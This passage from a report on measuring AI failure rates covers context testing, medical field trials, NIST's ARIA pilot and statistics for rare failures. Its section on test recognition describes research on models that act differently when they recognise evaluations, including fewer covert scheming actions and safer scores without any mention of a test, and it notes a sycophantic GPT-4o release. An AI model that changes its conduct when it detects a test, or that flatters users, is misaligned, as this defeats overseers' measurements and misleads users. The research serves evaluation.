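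Differences between the simulated and real conversations can also matter. OpenAI removes personal information from conversations before replaying them, and suspects this causes false flags for fabricated facts, perhaps more for one model than for another. To find such errors, people who don't know the source of a reply should label samples from both the simulation and real use, including replies the grader did not flag.

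### What outsiders can check

The registered forecasts are public, but the conversations are not, so nobody outside OpenAI can recount the failures. The same researchers built the method, made the forecasts and measured the outcomes, but they also published an unfavourable comparison with the previous rate and corrected mistakes that had made their method look better. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in some estimates.

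The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% accuracy on large changes (12 of 13) but doesn't mention that the method failed to beat the previous model's rate. No independent replication or detailed critique seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Another AI company could provide the most useful replication by registering forecasts from its own traffic before a release, not revising them, and having outside experts label a sample of the outcomes.

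## Testing the same model in different contexts

Replayed conversations reflect last month's mix of uses. An evaluator can also give the model the same tasks in several contexts and count the failures in each, to find out how the failure rate would change if the developer added a tool, launched the product in another country or built the model into an agent.

### Choosing what to vary

An evaluator could vary almost anything about a context, so the choice of what to vary should start from a list of past failures and a list of uses the developer plans to support. The table applies this to a medical chatbot, using invented launch plans and complaints.

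| Factor | Usual version | Changed version | Reason to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Clinical terms | A patient's own words | Vague requests cut agents' success on PHMForge |
| Information | Every relevant fact | One fact missing, or irrelevant details added | Models give definite advice without facts they need |
| Conversation length | First message | Same question after 30 messages | OpenAI's safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
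| Language | English | Spanish | Planned launch in Mexico |
| Tools | None | Access to medical records | Planned feature |
| Surrounding software | Direct reply | A second model checks each reply | Planned feature |
| User group | Adult patients | Parents asking about a child | Complaints from parents |

### When the better model depends on the use

Suppose an evaluator tests two models in chat and in agent work and finds these failure rates:

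| Model | Chat | Agent work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 8% |
| B | 3% | 4% |

If 80% of a product's use is chat, model A's expected failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%, and model B's is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 4% = 3.2%, so model A is better. If only 40% is chat, A's rate is 5.2% and B's is 3.6%, so B is better. Their rates are equal when chat makes up two thirds of use.

A single pass mark can't give the right decision for both deployments. On a test with equal numbers of chat and agent tasks, A fails 4.5% of the time and B fails 3.5%. A pass mark of 4% would reject A, which is right for the second product but wrong for the first. Moving the mark doesn't help, because B passes any mark that A passes. The evaluator should instead calculate the expected failure rate in each deployment and compare it with that deployment's limit. A developer who can use A for chat and B for agent work would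 get even lower failure rates, 1.6% in the first product and 2.8% in the second.

This example is a small factorial design, in which the evaluator tests every model in every context. The design separates a model's average failure rate from its interaction with context, which is how much more the context affects one model than another:

interaction = (A in agent work − A in chat) − (B in agent work − B in chat) = (8 − 1) − (4 − 3) = 6 percentage points

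If model and context did not interact, agent work would add the same number of points to both models' rates, and the same model would be better in every context.

In a two-by-two design like this one, the 95% interval for the interaction is twice as wide as the interval for the difference between the models' averages, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many cases. With 500 cases for each model in each context, the interaction's interval runs from about 2.6 to 9.4 points. With 100 cases, it runs from about −1.6 to 13.6, so the evaluator couldn't rule out zero.

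The number of combinations also grows quickly. Seven factors with two versions each give 2^7 = 128 combinations. A fractional factorial design tests a selection of them, and 16 well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate each factor's average effect if effects that need three or more factors together are small. But when a failure appears only when two factors combine, such as in long conversations in Spanish, the design can't always show which pair is responsible. The evaluator should test all four combinations of any suspicious pair.

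### Six models in four kinds of software

A preregistered experiment shows how much the software around a model can matter. The researcher gave six models 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, sycophancy, truthfulness, and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered in four setups, which produced 60,112 scored answers after exclusions.

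| Arrangement | How it works | Safe answers | Change from direct use, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers once | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | The model can reason in steps and use simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Critic | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question up, answers each part separately and combines the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

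The researcher decided in advance to treat any change of less than 2 points as practically no difference. By that standard, ReAct and the critic made no difference on average, but averaging cancelled out opposite effects. The critic lowered scores on the bias benchmark by about 7.6 points and raised them on the truthfulness benchmark by about 4.1. Only four of the 12 comparisons between an arrangement and direct use on a single benchmark showed a difference reliably within 2 points.

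The sycophancy results contain a reversal like the one in the invented example. The table shows the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Across the five models with valid sycophancy data, map-reduce changed the average by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama gained 18.8. Opus was the best of the five in direct use but fell behind GPT-5.2 in map-reduce. Judging by these questions alone, Opus is the better choice of the two only if direct use makes up more than about 68% of total use.

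Some predictions failed, including the researcher's expectation that the critic would make models refuse more harmless requests. They refused 32.0% with the critic and 30.9% without it (p = 0.10). On a control test of facts about AI, no arrangement made any model significantly worse, which suggests that the software didn't simply damage performance on everything.

Part of the loss under map-reduce came from how the experiment split the questions. Most were multiple choice, and splitting them usually left the answer options out of the parts. When the researcher put the options back for 200 questions, Opus recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek V3.2 66%, Mistral Large 2 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama none. In a small trial of 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with the experiment's version of map-reduce but only 4 with a commercial framework's version, which includes the original question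 at every step. Because versions of map-reduce can differ this much, an evaluator has to test the one that the product will use.

Instructions can matter more than the number of steps. In another part of the experiment, each model reviewed its answers in a chain of four calls. Accuracy on the bias questions stayed within 4 points of direct use when the instructions were neutral, but forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models more often answered that the text didn't contain the answer, even when it did. Similarly forceful instructions about common misconceptions raised truthfulness scores in all six models.

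The form of the question had large effects too. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the 70 questions that tested sycophancy, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% in multiple choice to 53.3% in open-ended form. Opus gained 32.9 points and GPT-5.2 only 2.9, so GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice but Opus led in open-ended form. This change of leader may be partly chance, because 70 questions is a small sample and Opus also led in multiple choice on the full set of 500. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the grading, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones.

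A new context can also break the grader. One scoring program looked for a capital letter as the model's answer, and it counted the pronoun "I" in longer replies as a choice. A researcher found the error by reading the replies, and fixing it reduced the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15. Evaluators should read replies from every context before comparing scores.

The experiment used benchmark questions and simple software, so its percentages are not failure rates in deployment. The researcher also built most of the test software with Opus, which could have favoured that model. With Opus excluded, the loss from map-reduce was still 5.6 points, but the small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer significant. The researcher also estimated how reliably one overall safety score would distinguish the models if the software and benchmarks changed. The estimate was 0.25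 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is far too uncertain to justify basing a release on such a score.

### A stress test of seven medical models

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, changed the text of the question instead of the software. They wrote 240 pairs of cases, each with a clean version and a changed one, with 40 pairs for each of six changes: irrelevant details, everyday language, a contradiction between the patient's account and the clinical findings, emotional language, events out of order, and different demographic details. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies, and its grades agreed well with clinicians' grades on a sample (weighted kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect).

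Five of the seven models identified the most urgent problem in 39 of the 40 clean cases, and the differences across all seven were not significant (p = 0.12). Switching to everyday language hardly affected the four large models, each of which then got 2 of those 39 wrong.

Contradictions had more effect. Shen and colleagues emphasise the flip rate, the share of correct answers that become wrong after the change. Their supplementary data also include answers that went from wrong to right.

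| Model | Correct before, of 40 | Became wrong | Became right | Correct after, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on medical text | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

GPT-5's flip rate is 9 out of 33, or 27%, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues suggest that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to patients, but they didn't test this. It's also unclear whether contradictions made GPT-5 less accurate, since nine new errors and five corrections could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.42). A flip rate ignores the corrections, so it can make ordinary variation look like harm. An evaluator should report both new errors and corrections, and run the clean version twice to see how often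 answers change on their own.

The same problem affects the claim that medical training made the small Qwen model less safe. The trained version was the least accurate both before and after the change, but with 14 new errors and 6 corrections, p ≈ 0.12. Shen and colleagues report p = 0.0005, but that value seems to come from a comparison with DeepSeek.

They also argue that the compressed model's low flip rate is falsely reassuring, because the model extracted so little information from other cases that it had no real judgement to change. A model that always gives the same answer would have a flip rate of zero. But this model got 37 of the 40 contradictory cases right, so its stability on that task appears to be real, though it was weak on a different task.

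That task was extracting the clinical facts from a patient's account. Shen and colleagues scored it with an index that rewards complete, accurate and short replies:

index = (share of facts found × share of stated facts that are correct) / log10(number of tokens + 1)

This formula can't give a value above 1 for any reply of nine or more tokens (words or word fragments), but the published averages reach 6.53. Some scaling step is probably missing from the paper, so the values are useful only for comparing models, and only if every model's values were scaled the same way.

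Subject to that reservation, emotional language lowered GPT-5's score on the index by 39% but raised DeepSeek's by 25% and Gemini's by 40%. GPT-5 had the highest average by a small margin when the accounts contained irrelevant details, but scored well below the other two models when the accounts were emotional.

When demographic details changed, the medically trained model treated 67.5% of pairs consistently, the lowest share of any model, while DeepSeek and Gemini had the highest at 90%. The overall difference between models was not significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the medically trained model and DeepSeek was significant when tested alone (p = 0.027), but choosing the lowest and highest scorers to compare makes a low p-value more likely.

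The evidence is too weak to support Shen and colleagues' recommendations of particular models for emergency triage, psychiatric intake and other settings. All the cases came from clinicians at one institution, there were only 40 pairs per change, and nobody has compared the scores with what happens to patients.

### When a change makes a different task

A context test is fair only if the correct answer stays the same and the model still has the information needed to reach it. Some of the medical pairs don't meet these conditions. In the published example of a demographic change, the first patient is a 45-year-old male engineer with a crushing sensation in his chest that lasts ten minutes. The second is a 68-year-old female cleaner who wants help with itchy feet and mentions that her chest felt "a bit tight just now". The symptoms, their duration and the patient's request have all changed,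 so a different answer wouldn't be evidence of bias. Age alone can also change the right advice about chest pain.

Other pairs have subtler problems. In the example for emotional language, only the clean version states that the symptoms are consistent with a heart attack. In the example for contradictions, the clean version already contains the contradiction, so the pair mainly tests a change of style.

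To catch such problems, two experts should answer both versions before any model does, without knowing which is the original. If their answers differ, the evaluator should rewrite the pair or treat the versions as separate tests. Removing a necessary fact always creates a separate test, because the right response changes from giving advice to asking a question. That test is still useful, but it needs its own answer key, and a change in the model's answer may be what the evaluator wants.

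Whether a change in context is fair also depends on what the result is used to claim. If map-reduce removes the answer options, a lower score doesn't show that the model has become less truthful. But if the real product also loses information between steps, its users will get wrong answers for the same reason, so the score is a fair measure of the product, though not of the model's underlying tendencies.

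### Recognising a test and acting on it

An evaluator can also vary how much a context looks like a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying so and acting on it. If a model recognises a test but gives the same answer it would have given a user, the measured failure rate is still correct.

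Experiments have produced different results on how often behaviour changes. Some researchers alter a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its recognition of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Abdelnabi and Salem did this in 2025, safety-related behaviour changed, but by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model.

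Other researchers edit the model's written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several of these experiments. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may come from models recognising the test. Aranguri and Bloom found that this reasoning raised one model's refusal rate on a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that it had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. These results can all be true if the effect depends on the model and the kind of failure being tested. If so, no standard correction will work, and an evaluator has to measure the effect for each new model.

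Searching the reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough. The same paper summarises another experiment, in which models trained on documents about evaluation design scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. Developers may also show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of test awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning but only 2.6% of the summaries.

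A common check is to discard the replies in which a model mentions a test and see whether the result holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this, and the difference it was studying remained. But the paper acknowledges that the grader could have missed some replies that mention a test, and the remaining replies may not be typical.

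A factorial test is more direct. The evaluator writes each task in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like an ordinary request, and counts failures in both. The evaluator also asks the model separately whether it thinks it is being tested, to check that it recognizes the test less often in the ordinary form. Suppose recognition falls from 95% in the exam form to 20% in the ordinary form, and the failure rate rises from 2% to 6%. Recognition then probably matters for this failure, provided that the two forms pose the same task. If the failure rate stays at 2%, recognition probably matters little.

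This factor should be weighted differently from the others because real requests rarely look like exams. The forecast in the first case should therefore be about 6%, not the 4% average of the two forms. Even 6% may be too low, since the model still recognised a fifth of the ordinary-looking tests as tests.

### Contexts that nobody tested

No evaluation can cover every context, and the next serious failure may come from one that nobody thought of. This problem is worse for a test with only one context. An evaluator can limit it by weighting the results by expected use, reporting the worst tested context beside the average, and stating what the tests left out.

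The weights can come from logs for an existing product and from the developer's plans for a new one. They are often uncertain, so it helps to report the break-even point, where the decision would change. In the invented example, that point is 67% chat. A developer who expects between 75% and 90% chat can choose model A with some confidence, but one who expects between 50% and 80% can't, because that range includes the break-even point.

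The worst context matters because a low average can hide a high failure rate among a small group of users. But the worst of many results is partly bad luck. If a model's true failure rate is 3% in each of 16 contexts and the evaluator runs 100 cases in each, the worst observed rate will typically be about 6%. The evaluator should therefore retest the model in that context with new cases and report the second result.

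Evaluators can include untested uses in the calculation by assuming a failure rate for them. Suppose the tested contexts cover 90% of expected use, with a weighted failure rate of 2.4% and a worst rate of 8%. If the remaining 10% is as bad as the worst tested context, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.96%. If every untested use fails, it is about 12%. A developer whose limit is 3% would be relying on the untested uses being no worse than the worst tested context. They could test more contexts or restrict the release to those already tested.

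## Field tests with real users

In the context tests described so far, an evaluator wrote every message and nobody had to act on the reply. A field test adds real users, who decide what to tell the system, whether to believe it and what to do next. Mistakes at any of these points can harm them, even if the model does the task well on its own.

Field tests differ in how many people they expose to a possible failure and how much those people have at stake. The table lists four designs, from least exposure to most.

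| Design | Failures it can reveal | Main cost | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited users with realistic tasks | Users leave out facts, misread replies or ignore good advice | Paying participants; experts to write and mark the tasks | The planned sample is complete, or a task distresses participants |
| Silent running beside existing practice | Errors and false alarms on the real mix of cases; faulty data feeds | Access to live data; experts to establish the right answers | There are enough true cases, or private data leaks |
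| Limited pilot | Staff follow bad advice; the system disrupts their work | Close supervision of every use | One severe failure, or too many lesser ones |
| Randomised or staged release | Worse outcomes than with the old version; failures that appear only among many users | Exposing many people; grading thousands of conversations | One severe failure, or a clear rise in a lesser one |

### What people do with a model's advice

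*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study, shows how much a test can miss when it leaves users out. The study recruited 1,298 UK adults to act out scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

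The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
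|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models' advantage disappeared in conversations with users, where they mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 95% alone. One reason is that users left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark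 room.

Even when the model mentioned the right condition, users often left it out of their final answer, which lost more of the advantage. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Users listed 1.33, and 39% of them were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Their shorter lists also gave them fewer chances to include a relevant condition, which makes the fall from 95% look somewhat worse than it is. The choice of action is a fairer comparison, with a gap of about 12 points between models alone and people using them.

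Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper proxies would have predicted these results. One was the models' scores on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. These scores were largely unrelated to how people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

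Simulated patients did little better as a proxy. For the choice of action, each extra point of accuracy among simulated patients went with only 0.20 to 0.33 of a point among people, depending on the model, compared with a full point for a perfect proxy. For naming conditions, there was no detectable relationship. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten runs or in none. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give an evaluator no reason to replace people with simulations on this task.

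The percentages are out of date because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. The participants were also acting out a script, without pain or fear, and real patients may describe their own symptoms better or worse.

A test like this is cheap by the standards of medical research. Paying the participants in the final sample £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting the doctors, the recruitment platform and the researchers' time.

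### NIST's ARIA pilot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tried a broader comparison of tests with and without users in its ARIA pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications covering three scenarios. TV Spoilers applications discuss a television series without giving away later episodes, Meal Planner applications adapt meals to a person's diet, and Pathfinder applications plan trips.

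Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal around their own dietary needs, and exchanged as many messages as they liked. The human testers then filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues.

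In the pilot report, NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Meal Planner looked much riskier in model testing than in field testing with ordinary users, while TV Spoilers and Pathfinder looked safer in model testing. So no fixed correction could convert model-testing scores into field-testing scores for all three.

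*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST calculated the scores. NIST converted every label and questionnaire answer to the same 0–10 scale and averaged the answers to each question. It then combined those averages into one score for annotators and one for users, and averaged the two to get the score for each level. Model testing had no users, so its score comes from annotators alone. For Meal Planner's field test, annotators gave 3.56 and users 2.03, which average to 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the three levels, so Meal Planner's 6.30 is its model testing score.

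Taking the highest score is a cautious rule, because a good result at one level can't hide a bad one at another. But it also gives the most weight to whichever level has an extreme result, and extreme results are more likely in small samples. NIST's script for testing Meal Planner had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one with the instruction "the more raw, the better".

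Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for Meal Planner's gap: users missed faults that annotators noticed, the application handled isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script didn't resemble real use. The published scores make it unlikely that missed faults are the main reason. Annotators also rated the field dialogues, giving them 3.56, far below the 6.30 they gave the scripted ones. Users rated the field dialogues more favourably than annotators did, but most of the gap is the difference between the annotators' scores for the two sets of dialogues.

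The TV Spoilers application got a high field score, where higher is worse, mainly because users gave it middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. They reported almost no spoilers. Annotators scored it 5.00 for broken rules in model testing but only 3.26 in field testing, counting both revealing spoilers and withholding permitted information as violations. Someone worried about leaks would therefore conclude that the application did better with users than in model testing, although its total score was worse.

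Part of the difference also comes from the questions, because field testing added some about users' opinions and irrelevant content to the five that annotators answered at every level. On those five questions alone, TV Spoilers averages 2.88 in field testing, only slightly above its 2.29 in model testing. Meal Planner averages 2.84, so its gap remains. Evaluators should ask the same questions in field and laboratory tests before attributing a difference to the users.

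NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful. Each application did a different task, so a two-point gap in scores could come from the model, the difficulty of the task or the choice of prompts. The scores also have no margins of error, although only 19 field testers took part. To compare two models, an evaluator would have to give both the same task, assign users to them at random and report the uncertainty.

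The scenarios are themselves proxies. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses TV spoilers to stand in for dangerous information, such as details of hazardous biological materials. This spares testers any real danger, but an application that withholds spoilers may still reveal how to make a toxin. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for oversight or certification, so a low score is not an official approval. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

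### Silent running beside existing practice

In a silent run, the system processes live cases while staff work as usual without seeing its output. The evaluator later compares the output with what turned out to be true. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for respiratory medicine, recommends that hospitals begin prospective tests with a silent run or a simulated workflow, using the exact model version and settings they plan to use in practice.

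A silent run shows how common the condition is among real patients, which a hand-picked test set can't do. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* summarises a 2026 prospective, multi-centre validation of the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which identifies hospital patients who may have sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the first a higher risk score 82% to 92% of the time. But its positive predictive value was only 0.13 to 0.26, so staff would get roughly three to seven false alarms for every correct one. A hospital that looked only at how well the model ranks patients could install a system whose alarms staff soon learn to ignore.

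The choice of cases can still make a system look better than it is. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician-blinded study of an autonomous primary-care system. Presumably, the clinicians made their diagnoses without seeing the system's. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters in which its confidence passed a preset threshold, and in 87.0% of those below the threshold.

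Reporting the higher figure is fair if the finished product also withholds its diagnosis below the threshold and passes the patient to a clinician. Otherwise users will see a lower rate of agreement. The study also selected encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, which excluded many of the patients a system is most likely to misjudge. Agreement with a clinician is only a proxy for a correct diagnosis, because the system and the clinician can make the same mistake.

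Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, argue that language models are not yet safe for triage without a clinician. Their criticism of how studies select patients doesn't depend on that conclusion.

The main burden of a silent run is establishing the right answer for each case. The run is also slow when the condition is rare. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 5,000 patients to collect 100 true cases.

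The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the system detects a danger that staff have missed. Someone outside the treating team should review urgent outputs as they arrive and step in when necessary, even though the case can then no longer be used as a test. A silent run can't show whether staff would have believed the system or whether they should have.

### A limited pilot

In a pilot, a small number of people use the output under supervision, which shows whether they catch its mistakes. Sivanathan and colleagues summarise a prospective study of a language model that advised clinicians in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Its guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of encounters included actively harmful recommendations, most often because the model suggested an unsuitable medicine or omitted a serious possible diagnosis. Clinicians followed the harmful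 advice, fully or in part, in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of all encounters.

If the rates of guideline agreement and harmful advice cover the same encounters, guideline agreement was a poor proxy for safety. At most 1% of encounters departed from the guidelines, so at least 6.8% of encounters, or about 87% of the harmful ones, contained harmful advice and still counted as agreeing with the guidelines.

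Follow-up found that no patient came to harm from the advice, but a larger study might find some harm, since many patients recover from minor illnesses even after poor treatment. Without a comparison group, the figures also can't show whether the model made care better or worse overall, because clinicians make harmful decisions when they don't use AI too.

A pilot's safeguards limit how far its results generalize. In another study that Sivanathan and colleagues describe, AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, took the medical histories of 100 urgent-care patients before their appointments. Clinic staff had excluded emergencies, and the patients each had one main complaint, spoke English and used a computer. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it. These precautions suit a first trial with real patients, but good results would support only supervised use of AMIE with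 similar patients. They would be little evidence of how it would handle an emergency unsupervised. The trial could also miss rare failures, since one that affects one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a trial of this size.

The team should write the stopping rule before the pilot begins. It should pause the pilot after one confirmed severe failure. For lesser failures, it can set a limit that allows for chance. Suppose the team will tolerate unsafe advice in 1% of conversations and plans 500 of them, so it expects up to five failures. It could stop the pilot once it confirms an eleventh. This rule would stop the pilot by mistake about 1% of the time if the true rate is 1%. If the true rate is 3%, it would stop the pilot nearly 90% of the time, usually before all 500 conversations had taken place.

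### Randomised and staged release

A randomised release gives the new version to randomly chosen users and leaves the rest on the old one, so a clear difference in outcomes between the two groups is probably due to the new version. Evaluators should keep each user on one version instead of assigning each conversation separately, since someone who switches between versions may carry habits or mistaken beliefs from one to the other.

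A staged release starts with a small share of users and expands if nothing goes wrong. This limits harm but doesn't provide a fair comparison by itself. If the first stage consists of volunteers, they may be more experienced than later users and notice more errors. A developer can combine a staged release with a randomized comparison by choosing each stage's users at random.

Data from real users can also mislead. OpenAI says it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update after users in the A/B test seemed to like it, even though some expert testers were uneasy about it.

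That unease didn't prove that the update was harmful, and a developer who delayed every release over a vague doubt would release very little. But the testers could have turned the doubt into a measurement by picking out replies that bothered them, defining the fault, and having graders check for it in conversations from both versions without knowing which was which.

Detecting a rise in sycophancy wouldn't have taken many conversations. Suppose 2% of the old model's conversations contained a sycophantic reply and 3% of the new model's did. Graders would need about 3,800 conversations from each version, each from a different user, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produces far more than that in a short trial. The graders could also have checked whether the replies users liked most were the sycophantic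 ones.

A staged release would have helped only if each stage had lasted long enough for the fault to appear. The sycophancy took about two days to notice even after the full rollout, and might have taken longer to notice among far fewer users. A small stage can also expose many people to a fault, since 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users was 5 million at the time.

### Whether a benchmark can justify deployment

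Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that no benchmark should justify clinical use. They say benchmarks are useful for developing methods and choosing promising candidates, but hospitals need other evidence, such as prospective studies, before deploying a system. They write that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results have brought clear clinical benefits.

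The second half of that evidence also counts against using benchmarks to choose which systems to test. If systems with modest scores can help patients, a hospital that tests only the top scorers will miss them. A benchmark used this way should therefore have a low pass mark that removes only clearly unfit systems.

One version of the abstract of *Position* states that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness", while the conference version says they often reveal very little about it. The milder claim is easier to defend, because a benchmark that had repeatedly predicted results with patients would provide real evidence about the next model. The exam questions in the Oxford study did not predict such results.

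*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and deployment comes from unstated assumptions rather than poor design. For example, a benchmark that supplies a complete medical history assumes that patients will provide one. The paper recommends that evaluators state such assumptions, test them and change the benchmark to correct any that prove false. This is a useful way to improve a proxy, but field tests are still necessary because testing an assumption about what patients will say requires patients.

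The strongest objection to Zhang and colleagues is that field trials are slow, and the model may be replaced before they end, leaving a hospital with strong evidence about a system it can no longer buy. Benchmarks take hours, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks let researchers work quickly and measure progress consistently. The slowness of trials is a bigger problem if hospitals repeat their validation after every model update, as *RESPClinBench* recommends.

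The Oxford study partly supports this reply. By the time it appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had moved on from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 series. But collecting the data took less than eight weeks, and most of the delay came from analysis, peer review and publication. A developer who ran the same test privately could have had results before the next major model. The reply is much stronger for trials that must follow patients for months to see whether they recover.

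Field trials are rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, up to late 2025, that found only 19 randomised prospective trials using real-world data. The speed at which models are replaced can't explain this, because many of the other studies also tested models that have since been replaced.

An evaluator can avoid much of the delay by reserving long trials for questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether clinicians notice harmful advice or how a clinic should supervise the system. For each new model version, the evaluator can run a short test with recruited users, repeating the same scenarios and comparing the results with the previous version's. Between these tests, the evaluator can rely on a cheaper proxy, such as simulated patients, but only if that proxy has already predicted the results of several field tests. If a new version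 changes how the system talks to users, for example by asking more questions before it gives advice, the evaluator should test it with people again.

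## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

Field tests and replayed conversations miss the rarest failures, but evaluators still need a rough estimate of how often the serious ones will happen.

### What a clean result proves

If a failure has probability p in each of n independent conversations, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would produce a sample with no failures less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

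| Conversations with no failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The bound assumes that the grader would have noticed a failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures, but the chance that a sample of a million contains any is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 10%. An evaluator with a million conversations would therefore usually find no failures, just as they would with a model that never fails.

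Measuring a low failure rate takes even more data than ruling it out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million replies.

### Sampling risky uses more heavily

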